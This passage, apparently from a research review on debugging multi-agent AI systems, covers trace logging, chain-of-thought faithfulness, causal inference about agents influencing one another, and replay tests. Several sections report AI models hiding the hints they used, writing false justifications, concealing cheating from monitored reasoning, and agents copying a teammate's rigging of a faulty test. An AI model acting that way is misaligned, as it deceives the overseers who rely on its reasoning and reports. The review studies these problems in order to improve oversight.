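The conventions are still in development. Recent versions added a span for retrieving documents and a count of the tokens a model spends on reasoning, according to the database company Greptime (2026). The software vendor TrueFoundry says the conventions now also cover memory operations. The reasoning-token count shows how much a model reasoned but doesn't record what it wrote.

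Wu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGraph*, note that existing monitoring platforms track prompts, outputs, delays and costs, but people still have to read long traces to work out the reasons for a decision. Their tool uses a language model to turn a trace into a diagram of agents, tasks, tools and outputs, and links each element to the lines that support it. This makes a trace easier to check, but the diagram can't add information that is missing from the trace.

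### Memory, the outside world and the order of events

Even if the operator records every message, some gaps remain, including one created by memory that agents carry from run to run. Suppose an agent saves a note in run 12 that a client dislikes long reports, and in run 40 it leaves out a table the client needed. The trace of run 40 may show the agent reading the note, but the reason it wrote the note is in the trace of run 12. If the agent has rewritten its notes since then, the operator may not know which version it read. Saving a copy of the memory at the start of each run would solve that problem.

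Logs can also leave out the state of the outside world. A log may store the text that a web search returned, but not the rest of the website, which may have changed by the time anyone investigates. A coding agent's log may show that a test failed without showing that a person had just edited one of the files. This matters because agents that browse the web, edit code or otherwise deal with external systems often fail. Chen and colleagues, who built the TraceElephant dataset, found that such agents were responsible for about half of the failures they studied.

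The order of events in a log can also be misleading when several agents act at once. Suppose agent A starts a model call at 10:00:00 and receives the reply at 10:00:20. Agent B's warning arrives at 10:00:05. A log sorted by finish time will list the warning before A's action, as though A had ignored it. But A's input was fixed at 10:00:00, so the warning couldn't have affected that action.

Spans avoid this mistake because they have start times, but clocks on different machines may disagree. Suppose A saves a file at 0.12 seconds past the minute by its own clock, and B opens the file at 0.10 seconds by another. B seems to have opened the old version. But if A's clock is 0.05 seconds fast and B's is right, A saved the file at 0.07 seconds and B opened the new version. A version number on the file, recorded whenever an agent opens or saves it, would show which version B opened without relying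 on clocks.

### How much do the missing inputs matter?

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of the first gap, the missing inputs. They ran three systems on public test tasks and kept the 220 of 380 runs that failed. Of these, 85 came from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software bugs. For SWE-Agent, they treated functions such as planning and tool use as separate agents.

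To collect the data, the researchers placed a program between each system and its language model. The program recorded every request and reply without changing the agents. Each trace contains the input and output of every step, the results of tool calls, and metadata such as the agents' prompts and tools and the system's design and code.

Three people with experience of building such systems labelled the responsible agent and the step at which failure became inevitable. Agreement between their first independent labels was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

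In the main experiment, the language model GPT-4o received the same failed runs with different parts of the trace removed. In one version, it read everything at once. In the other, it worked as a log-reading agent that could list the outputs of all steps, open the input and output of any one step, and submit an answer. GPT-4o also had the correct answer to each task, or the test results for software tasks.

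| Available to GPT-4o | Log-reading agent: right agent | Log-reading agent: right step | All at once: right agent | All at once: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% | 62% | 28% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% | 55% | 21% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% | 54% | 18% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% | 51% | 16% |

The runs and labels are the same in every row, so the differences come from the information available. Chen and colleagues report a 76% improvement in step accuracy, which is the relative gain from 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points. Most of that gain depends on the inputs, because removing only the inputs lowers step accuracy by 11 points.

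Inputs matter more for finding the step where a failure began than for finding the agent responsible. Agents' roles are often clear from what they write, so a reader can guess that the agent in charge of browsing was responsible for a browsing failure. To find the step, the reader has to know what information each agent had received at the time. In the bridge example, the researcher's input would show whether the search had returned 1913, 1931 or no year.

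Chen and colleagues also examined the 184 failed runs in the older Who&When dataset, whose logs contain only outputs. They judged that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause of failure from the log in at least 21% of these runs. For one such run, they restored the missing inputs by rerunning the original system, and the ambiguity largely disappeared. Low scores on Who&When are therefore partly due to its incomplete logs.

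But GPT-4o still missed about 70% of the faulty steps when it had full traces. Without the correct answer to the task, the log-reading agent's step accuracy fell to 26%. It rose to 33% when the method could also correct the supposed mistake, re-run the system from that step, and observe the next three steps. That is a gain of about seven runs out of 220, and re-runs vary by chance. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones would probably find more faulty steps.

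Chen and colleagues also model all three systems as letting only one agent act at a time. The results are therefore weak evidence about logs of agents that work simultaneously, where the order of events may also be uncertain.

### Why a written reason may not be the real one

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like a direct explanation of the agent's actions.

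The operator may not have the full text of an agent's reasoning, however. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed vendors' documentation in May 2026, reports that OpenAI gives customers summaries of the reasoning and a token count, but not the original text. Anthropic can return the full text, a summary or nothing, and returns nothing by default for some models, including Fable. A language model writes the summaries, and it may leave out the sentence that mattered.

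Even the full text may not give the operative reason, the one that actually determined the action. When a model chooses an action, it works from its whole context, which includes the original input as well as the reasoning it has just written. Something in the input can therefore affect the action in at least two ways that the text doesn't reveal:

- It can affect the action directly, whatever the reasoning says.
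- It can affect which arguments the model writes down, without appearing among them.

Researchers test for this by adding a hint to the input and comparing the model's answers with and without it. If the answer changes to match the hint, they know the hint made a difference and can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

In an early experiment, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the answer options to favour one of them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the favoured option, but their explanations never mentioned the reordering. It also describes a model that was told the answer to a calculation was 4. The model's reasoning presented the intermediate value 0.8 as a step towards the answer, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to find a value that would fit.

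Models trained to reason at length do better, but their reasoning is still an incomplete record. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two such models hints about test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to the magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). An operator who relied on Claude's reasoning would have missed the cause of those answers three times out of four. When the researchers then rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false arguments for these answers instead of mentioning the hints.

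*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tracks this process during training. A model learned arithmetic from problems that came with hints. About 75% of the hints were correct, so the model could score about 75% by copying them. As training went on, it followed wrong hints more often, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them. Somebody comparing its reasoning before and after training would have had trouble telling what had changed. Four modified training methods made the reasoning more faithful, so the problem isn't inevitable.

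Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object to testing the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning by checking if it mentions a hint the model was given. In work that Exame describes, they showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test counted as faithful by other measures. Reasoning that omits the hint isn't necessarily useless, since its steps may have led to the answer. But an operator looking for the cause of a change still needs to know about the hint and can't learn of it from that reasoning.

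*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning varies with where and how the model receives a hint. A result for hints in test questions may therefore not hold for an agent that gets the same information in a teammate's message.

### Does the reasoning affect the action?

Another way to test written reasoning is to change the text and see whether the action changes. Researchers have cut reasoning short, removed steps and inserted errors. If the model still gives the same answer, it probably didn't depend on that part of the text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which uses inserted errors, concludes that the text's causal role depends on the task's difficulty.

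*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows that it also depends on how settled the choice already is. The researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning at 240 points and estimated how likely it was at that moment to take the action it eventually took. They then ran three tests at each point, 720 in total, each time adding one sentence and making the agent act immediately. The sentence claimed that the agent's second choice was correct, supported its first choice, or named no action.

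The main analysis covered the 201 cases where the sentence argued for an action other than the one the agent eventually took. Sentences changed the agent's preference less when the eventual action was already more probable (a correlation of −0.42) and when they came later in the reasoning (−0.44). Reasoning can influence an action, but a sentence near the end may have little effect because the choice is almost settled. An operator who assumes the last line before an action caused it could easily be wrong.

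### Will written reasons become less informative?

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. OpenAI researchers also found that newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their steps in detail, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

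In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such changes by studying how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after the first stage of training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their reasoning.

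Wang, Low and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring to get harder. Evidence that a model can control its reasoning doesn't prove that it uses this ability to deceive. In some of the tests, models with more control were reportedly no better at evading monitors.

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a test from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which the reward in a small training run depended partly on the reasoning text. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to cheating became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of cheats that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reward didn't depend on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed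 about the same. An operator who tracked cheating by searching the first model's reasoning would have concluded that it was falling when it was rising.

Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it helped in every case.

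### Stated reasons as hypotheses

Despite these problems, written reasoning often contains information that a record of actions lacks. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

Seeing an agent's reasoning can also make a reviewer worse at catching violations. Exame describes a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of another model's behaviour. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The reviewer may have accepted innocent explanations given in the reasoning, but OpenAI's report on the test doesn't explain the difference. The report also doesn't give the number of records, so it is hard to know how general the result is.

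It is safer to treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and work out what else should be true if it is correct. Suppose the researcher in the bridge team wrote that it had estimated the opening year because the search found nothing. The operator can check the full trace to see whether the search result contained a year. If it contained 1913, the stated reason is wrong. If it contained no year, the operator can supply a page that gives the right year and see whether the researcher uses it.

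Vaid's experiments on cheating show how useful agents' stated reasons can be. Agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying it. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable".

Vaid notes that written reasoning can omit real causes, so relies more on experiments that changed the record's description of the cheat. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a single line was added stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. The agents had named a real cause, but not the only one, since about two thirds of them still copied the cheat. Vaid suggests that the cheat also gave them working code for a test that no honest solution could pass.

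## Can records alone show that one agent influenced another?

Vaid could tell that agents copied a teammate's cheat because the experiments controlled which agents saw one. Most operators have only a record in which several agents began to do the same thing. Suppose coding agent A starts skipping its tests on Monday, and agent B starts on Tuesday. There are at least three possible explanations:

- B copied A.
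- A and B were alike from the start, perhaps because they run on the same model with similar prompts, and both were going to skip tests sooner or later.
- Both met the same conditions, such as a tighter deadline.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates this with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? You might jump because your friend's example inspired you, because you became friends through a shared enjoyment of jumping off bridges, or because the bridge is collapsing under both of you. Holding your friend back would tend to keep you from jumping only if your friend influences you. Similarly, correcting agent A will help with agent B only if B is copying A.

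### The reflection problem

Suppose an operator has data on many teams and wants to know whether agents respond to their teammates' behaviour. A common model is

y_i = a + b ȳ + c z̄ + d z_i

Here y_i is the behaviour of agent i, z_i is one of its characteristics, and ȳ and z̄ are the team averages. The number b is the effect of the team's behaviour, c is the effect of the team's characteristics, and d is the effect of the agent's own characteristic.

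The difficulty is that ȳ is itself made up of the agents' behaviour. Averaging the equation over the team and solving for ȳ gives

ȳ = ( a + (c + d) z̄ ) / (1 − b)

So a team's average behaviour, ȳ, depends only on its average characteristic, z̄. Across teams the two move together exactly, and more data of the same kind can't show which of them the agents respond to. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). Someone who knows nothing about mirrors and sees a person and their reflection move together can't tell which one is causing the other to move.

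In this invented example, two teams write reports, and z_i is the number of requests for detail in an agent's prompt:

| Agent | Team | Requests in its prompt | Team's average requests | Report length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 pages |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 pages |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 pages |
| D | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 pages |

B and C have the same number of requests, but C writes two pages more. Three explanations fit all four reports exactly:

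- **Copying:** each agent writes 1 page, plus 1 per request in its own prompt, plus half the team's average length.
- **Teammates' characteristics:** each agent writes 2 pages, plus 1 per request in its own prompt, plus 1 for each request in the team's average prompt, perhaps because the agents can read one another's prompts.
- **Shared conditions:** the agents ignore one another. Each writes 2 pages plus 1 per request in its own prompt, and the topic adds 2 pages in team 1 and 4 in team 2.

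If the operator removes a one-page summary from every agent's template, reports get one page shorter under the second and third explanations. Under the first, they get two pages shorter on average, because each agent also responds to its teammates' shorter reports.

If the operator can rule out shared conditions, the gap between B and C shows that teammates have some effect, but not whether it comes from their behaviour or their characteristics. Overlapping groups can help separate the two. Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the reflection problem is a special case, and that it disappears in a more general model where agents care about several groups. Suppose B works with A in one team and with E in another, and A and E have no other connection. If A's reports get longer whenever E is prompted for more detail, E's prompt is probably affecting A through B's behaviour. This inference requires the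 operator to know which agents respond to which, and that A and E don't share some other condition.

### Similarity and copying in a network

Records of who dealt with whom, and when, contain much more than team averages. Shalizi and Thomas prove that they still can't separate copying from similarity if similar individuals tend to form links and nobody has recorded the trait that makes them similar. Applied to agents A and B, the argument has three steps:

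1. A's behaviour on Monday is a clue to A's hidden trait.
2. Because similar agents tend to work together, A's trait is a clue to B's.
3. B's trait affects what B does on Tuesday.

A's behaviour on Monday therefore helps to predict B's on Tuesday, even if B never saw what A did. This is still true after taking B's own behaviour on Monday into account, because that behaviour is only an imperfect guide to B's trait.

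One-sided friendships, which some researchers had hoped would get around this, can also mislead. The idea was that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a common cause should affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas tested this on 5,000 simulated networks of 400 people who never influenced one another, but whose friendships and behaviour were both affected by a hidden trait. With no influence, the estimates should have fallen above and below zero about equally often. Instead, the estimated influence of a named friend was negative in 4,010 networks, and the difference between the two directions was positive in about 77%.

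The opposite mistake, attributing copied behaviour to a shared trait, is also possible. In another simulation, each individual had one of two permanent traits and started with a random choice between two options. Individuals with the same trait were more likely to be neighbours, and they repeatedly copied a random neighbour's choice. One choice soon became more common among those with one trait, although the trait did not affect anyone's choice. In one run, this association reversed and then reversed back. An operator who saw a similar pattern might conclude that agents on one model prefer a certain tool, when they had only copied their neighbours.

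### What would separate them

According to Shalizi and Thomas, researchers can measure copying if they record either the traits that affect behaviour or the traits that affect who is linked to whom. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) points out that such data on people are very expensive and that existing datasets are unlikely to contain enough of them. Operators of AI agents can collect such data more easily, because they can record each agent's model, prompt and memory, and may know the rule an orchestrator uses to form teams. They can also assign teammates at random, so that similar agents are no more likely than others to work together. They still need to record shared conditions such as deadlines.

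Another approach is to compare A with an agent that is linked to B in the same way but can't have influenced it. Suppose B's behaviour is just as closely related to that of another agent that runs on the same model but whose messages B never received. Then similarity is enough to explain the relationship between A and B.

Shalizi and Thomas also propose a test that does not use the links. Researchers split the network into random halves many times and check whether the past behaviour of one half helps predict the behaviour of the other. Shalizi and Thomas warn that this test may rarely detect influence that exists. It also fails if one individual's hidden trait can affect another individual directly, without any visible behaviour in between.

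An operator with a full trace can at least rule out influence. If nothing agent A produced reached agent B's inputs, whether directly, through other agents or through shared files, B didn't copy A. Finding A's message among B's inputs shows only that B could have copied it.

### Measuring influence in bits

Researchers often summarise the relationship between two agents' actions by their mutual information, which is how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other:

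I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) ]

Here p(a, b) is how often actions a and b occur together, and p(a) p(b) is how often they would if they were unrelated. If two agents each go left half the time and right half the time, their actions share 0 bits when they are unrelated, 0.19 bits when they match three times out of four, and 1 bit when they always match. Researchers look for influence by comparing one agent's action with the other agent's next action.

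Grupen used this measure on three simulated pursuers chasing a faster evader on a map whose edges wrap around. For comparison, Grupen included greedy pursuers, which each ran straight at the evader and ignored their teammates. Their score rose slightly when they were much slower than the evader, although it should have stayed as flat as that of pursuers moving at random. Grupen calls this phantom coordination. In a recording of greedy pursuers moving at 40% of the evader's speed, they formed a triangle around the evader for 60 steps. Two came from above and below, while the third switched between left and right as the shortest route changed.

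The pursuers looked coordinated because they were all reacting to the same evader. They may also have influenced one another through the evader. It runs from all three, so when one pursuer moves, the evader moves too, and the others turn to follow it. An experimenter who pushed one pursuer aside would then see the others respond, although none of them takes any notice of its teammates. Evidence that agents influence one another therefore does not always show that they are coordinating.

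Pursuers trained with Grupen's method shared up to 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 for the other strategies. A comparison with pursuers trained the same way but unable to see their teammates gives better evidence of coordination. Those pursuers failed once their speed fell to 80% of the evader's, while pursuers that could see their teammates still succeeded at 50% of its speed.

Transfer entropy is a related measure that takes B's own past into account:

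T(A → B) = I( B's next action; A's current action | B's current action )

It is the amount by which A's current action improves a prediction of B's next action, for someone who already knows what B is doing now. Longer histories can be used too. These invented cases show how the two measures can mislead:

| What happens | Does A affect B? | Mutual information with B's next action | Transfer entropy |
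|---|---|---|---|
| A moves at random and B copies each move one step later | Yes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A and B both follow the same random signal, which reaches B one step later | No | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A alternates between left and right, and B copies A's last move | Yes | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A moves at random; B repeats its own last move if A went left and switches if A went right | Yes | 0 bits | 1 bit |

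The first two cases produce identical records, so no statistic calculated from the two agents' actions could distinguish them. In the third case, transfer entropy misses the copying because B's own past already predicts its moves. In the fourth, mutual information misses an influence that transfer entropy detects.

A message between agents can be related to what its sender sees or does without changing what the receiver does. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Ryan Lowe and colleagues call the relationship with the sender positive signalling and the effect on the receiver positive listening. They found that trained agents can send messages that predict their own next actions while the receivers largely ignore them. An operator who measured only signalling would mistake this for communication. To measure listening, researchers can change the message and see whether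 the receiver acts differently.

### Synergy in guessing groups

Information decomposition is a way to study what several agents' actions reveal together. For two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y, it splits the total information into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Information about an outcome is redundant if either of two sources provides it alone, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, and an alarm sounds if the results differ. Neither toss alone helps to predict the alarm, but together they determine it, so there is 1 bit of synergy. Neither agent affects the other. The synergy comes from the way the alarm combines their tosses, so it isn't evidence that the agents interacted.

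The split also depends on which of several competing definitions of redundancy researchers choose. They need a definition because measuring the information from X₁, from X₂ and from both together gives only three equations for four unknown parts. Riedl and Rosas (2026) note in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a full decomposition is also impractical for six or more sources, so researchers often analyse pairs or triplets.

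In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied these ideas to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. In each round, every agent names a number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all adjust their guesses in the same way, the total tends to swing back and forth past the target, so behaving differently from one another helps.

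Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three randomly assigned prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second prompt also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

The third prompt clearly changed the groups' behaviour. Three agents' current guesses, taken together, helped predict the group's next error under this prompt (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) but did little to help under the other two. Agents also differed more consistently from one another under the third prompt. However, the three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them, and the groups' success rates did not differ significantly between prompts.

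The evidence for synergy is less stable. In a test of pairs of agents, synergy was significant in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas, and 18% with the third prompt. In a test of the whole group's error, about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance, but tests that pooled the groups were highly significant.

In another check of pairs, Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins instead of two. After correcting for how simple agents with no coordination would play, Riedl found synergy only under the third prompt (p = 0.025). Correcting instead for steady trends over time showed synergy under the other two prompts but not the third. Riedl considers the first correction stricter and more relevant, but which prompts show synergy depends on the correction used.

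Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl also tested whether the third prompt improved performance by increasing synergy, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

Riedl and Rosas want researchers to use information decomposition whenever they claim that a system's behaviour is emergent. They argue that such claims are often too vague to dispute, and propose calling behaviour emergent only if the parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They would keep simpler measures, but make clear which kind of information each one picks up. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't specify what counts as a part, which outcome to use or how far ahead to look, and that detecting synergy establishes less than identifying its cause.

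The proposal would make claims of emergence easier to test. Its condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the two coin-tossing agents also meet it. Riedl's random assignment of prompts is more informative than the synergy scores for an operator who wants to know why a group changed.

### Who started the themes on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents were discussing their own consciousness and had founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and that a flaw let people post as any agent. Many people had taken the discussions and the religion as a sign of what agents do when left to themselves.

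Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from human prompting by using the public record of 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over 14 days. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, at least four hours apart, to look at the site and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore measured how irregular each agent's posting was:

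coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / mean interval

Only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts could be classified. Li counted the 15.3% with a score below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a score above 1 as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided.

Li then looked for the first agent to post on each of six viral themes and found that none was clearly autonomous. But Li could classify only four of the six agents by timing, three as irregular and one as in between. If these four had been picked at random from all the agents Li classified, the chance that none would be autonomous would be 0.847⁴, or about 51%. The finding is therefore very weak evidence that people started the themes.

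Li also points out that the themes became less common after an outage, as expected if people had been promoting them. But the phrase "my human" declined more than talk of consciousness did, and Li attributes that phrase to the platform's instructions to agents. Themes on a new forum may also fade without any change in human prompting.

### The outage as a natural experiment

The outage is also Li's main evidence that irregular timing indicates human influence. A security breach took the site offline for a reported 44 hours, and operators then had to reconnect their agents. (The study's exact start and end times are 68 hours apart, but elsewhere it gives a later start date that would fit 44 hours.) Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-influenced agents returned first.

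But elsewhere the study reports that the share of autonomous agents rose from 9.2% around the time of the outage to 47.9% in the days after the restart. Li says this happened because autonomous agents didn't need to be reconnected and returned before the human operators did. This contradicts the earlier explanation. If either order of return counts as support for the method, the outage is a weak test of it.

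The outage may also have made regular agents look irregular. An agent that posted every four hours, ten times before the outage and ten times after, would have 18 intervals of 4 hours and one of about 48. Its score would be about 1.6, well inside the human-influenced range. Li describes removing intervals of less than a second but not the gap left by the outage.

This could explain why so many early returners were irregular, because agents that posted before the outage had the gap in their records and the many agents that joined later did not. It could also affect the four classified agents that started viral themes. All four posted on those themes before the outage, so any still active afterwards would have had the gap too.

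### Other reasons for irregular timing

An autonomous agent can post irregularly even without an outage, because it decides each time it wakes whether to post. If it has a 50% chance of posting each time, its score is √0.5, or about 0.71, which is outside the autonomous range. Technical faults and changes of settings would raise the score further.

Regular timing does not prove autonomy either. An operator can write a religion into an agent's personality file and let the agent post on schedule. The typical agent in Li's autonomous group posted 11.3 times a day, which is hard to reconcile with a schedule that wakes agents at most six times a day. Some may have followed a different schedule or a simple script.

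Li looked for support in two other signals, the wording of posts and the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts. Neither was significantly related to timing (p = 0.20 and p = 0.42). Li interprets this to mean that each signal captures a different aspect of human involvement. It could equally mean that timing has little to do with human involvement, or that the keyword search used to judge the wording was too crude. Li also reports that posts by irregular agents were concentrated in groups of promotional and spam content, which gives the method some support. But the study had no posts of known origin, so the accuracy of its classifications is unknown.

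Li's evidence of coordinated accounts is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on one day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Independent agents reacting to new posts would be unlikely to comment so close together hundreds of times. A shared operator or script is a much better explanation than copying.

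The agents' software could log whether a scheduled wake-up or a person's message triggered each post. Such a log would be a far more reliable way than timing to answer Li's question about who started the themes, but it would not explain how the themes spread. Consciousness came up in 14,783 posts and comments, and the agents that wrote them may have copied one another. They may also have been likely to raise the subject anyway, because they ran on similar models or because the platform's instructions suggested starting a discussion about life as an agent.

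## What does re-running a failed run with one change prove?

An operator who can restore a run to the point just before a suspected step can change that step and let the agents continue. In the bridge example, the operator would replace the researcher's invented 1931 with 1913 and see whether the team now answers 85. Of all the methods for explaining a single failed run, this kind of replay comes closest to testing the counterfactual that defines a decisive error.

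Systems commonly restore an earlier point in a run in one of two ways. Some save a checkpoint of their full state at each step and load the one for the chosen step. Others start again from the beginning and feed the agents recorded model and tool replies until they reach that step. In both cases, the agents generate everything after the edit again.

### The four stages of DoVer

Ma and colleagues automated this procedure in DoVer, short for "do-then-verify":

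1. **Split the log.** A language model finds the points where the team made a new plan. Each stretch from one plan to the next counts as a separate attempt.
2. **Diagnose.** For each attempt, a model names a suspected step and agent and gives a reason.
3. **Write an edit.** A model rewrites either the orchestrator's plan or its instruction to another agent.
4. **Replay.** The system keeps everything before the suspected step, inserts the edit and continues. It does this three times per edit.

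A diagnosis counts as confirmed if at least two of the three replays succeed. If fewer succeed, a model checks whether the agents followed the edit and how many milestones of a human solution they reached. The diagnosis is partly confirmed if the agents followed the edit and got clearly further in at least two replays, and refuted if they followed it without getting clearly further. All other cases are inconclusive.

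| Task set | Edits tested | Replays that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, tasks from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, other easy tasks | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

The first three sets contain mostly web research by Magentic-One, and the last contains maths problems solved by a different team of agents. On the research tasks, DoVer turned 18 to 28% of failed attempts into successes and clearly confirmed or refuted about 30 to 60% of its diagnoses.

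The 49% on maths problems is the hardest figure to interpret. The agents had solved 2,186 of 2,400 problems at the first try, so some of the 214 failures may have been bad luck, and a second try might have fixed them without any edit. On AssistantBench, 26 of 28 runs had failed, so recoveries by chance were probably rarer. Ma and colleagues also tried two methods in which a model criticises the finished run and improves the answer, and neither repaired any of 26 failures. However, these methods don't replay the run from the same step with nothing changed, which would show how much the edit added.

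### Why the same run can end differently

A failed run can succeed when replayed unchanged, because the agents may act differently the second time. Setting a language model's temperature to 0 makes it always pick the most probable word, but Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that the outputs of models on shared servers still vary. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 gives 1.00 from left to right, but 1.01 if the two small numbers are added first. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything the agent does afterwards may change.

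External services can also respond differently during a replay. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a request to Wikipedia succeeded the first time but returned an error during the replay. In another case, three replays with identical histories and a temperature of 0 produced three different wrong answers.

Luan and colleagues took 536 failed runs by three kinds of multi-agent team and ran the tasks again from the beginning. The same failure recurred in 68% of runs. Most of the other runs failed in a different way, since only 6.9% of the tasks succeeded within three tries. Of 54 runs that had originally succeeded, 39 failed at least once in three repeats.

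The chance of a lucky recovery differs greatly between systems, so an operator has to measure it for the run in question. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, studied 62 failures by single agents in a simulated back office. When they went back to a random step, repeated the agent's original action and let the agent continue, it succeeded 27.7% of the time.

### How many replays are enough?

Suppose an operator replays a failed run ten times from the suspected step without changing anything, and three of the replays succeed. With one edit, eight out of ten succeed. The estimated effect of the edit is 80% − 30% = 50 percentage points.

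If the operator had run only one edited replay, its success would have been weak evidence that the edit helped, because a useless edit would also succeed 30% of the time. DoVer's two-out-of-three rule is stricter, but a useless edit would still pass it in 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22% of cases. If unedited replays succeeded only 5% of the time, a useless edit would pass in less than 1% of cases. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often unedited replays succeed, which the rule doesn't measure.

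Ten replays of each kind are enough to suggest that the edit helps. If it made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would appear about 3.5% of the time. The size of the gain is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 74 points. Narrowing the margin to 20 points either way takes about 36 replays of each kind, and narrowing it to 10 takes about 140. Smaller effects are harder to detect. The operator needs around 90 replays of each kind to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result for an edit that raises success from 30% to 50%.

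The unedited replays must start from the same step as the edited ones. Shah points out that redoing one step also makes the agent redo every later step. Suppose only step 4 matters, and the agent gets it right half the time. Replaying from an edited step 1 will then fix half the runs, even though step 1 is irrelevant. Unedited replays from step 1 will succeed just as often, so comparing the two shows that the edit made no difference.

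### What a successful edit shows

If edited replays succeed clearly more often than unedited ones, the edit was enough to make success more likely from that point. The edited step may still not be the only cause of the failure, or the original one. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 repairs the run, and so does correcting the amount at step 40.

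In one of their recorded runs, which had 44 steps, the agent failed to send a customer a correct email about compensation. Canale and Soulis asked 13 language models to repair the run by changing one action. These are some of the results:

| Edit | Edited replays that succeeded | Unedited replays from the same step that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
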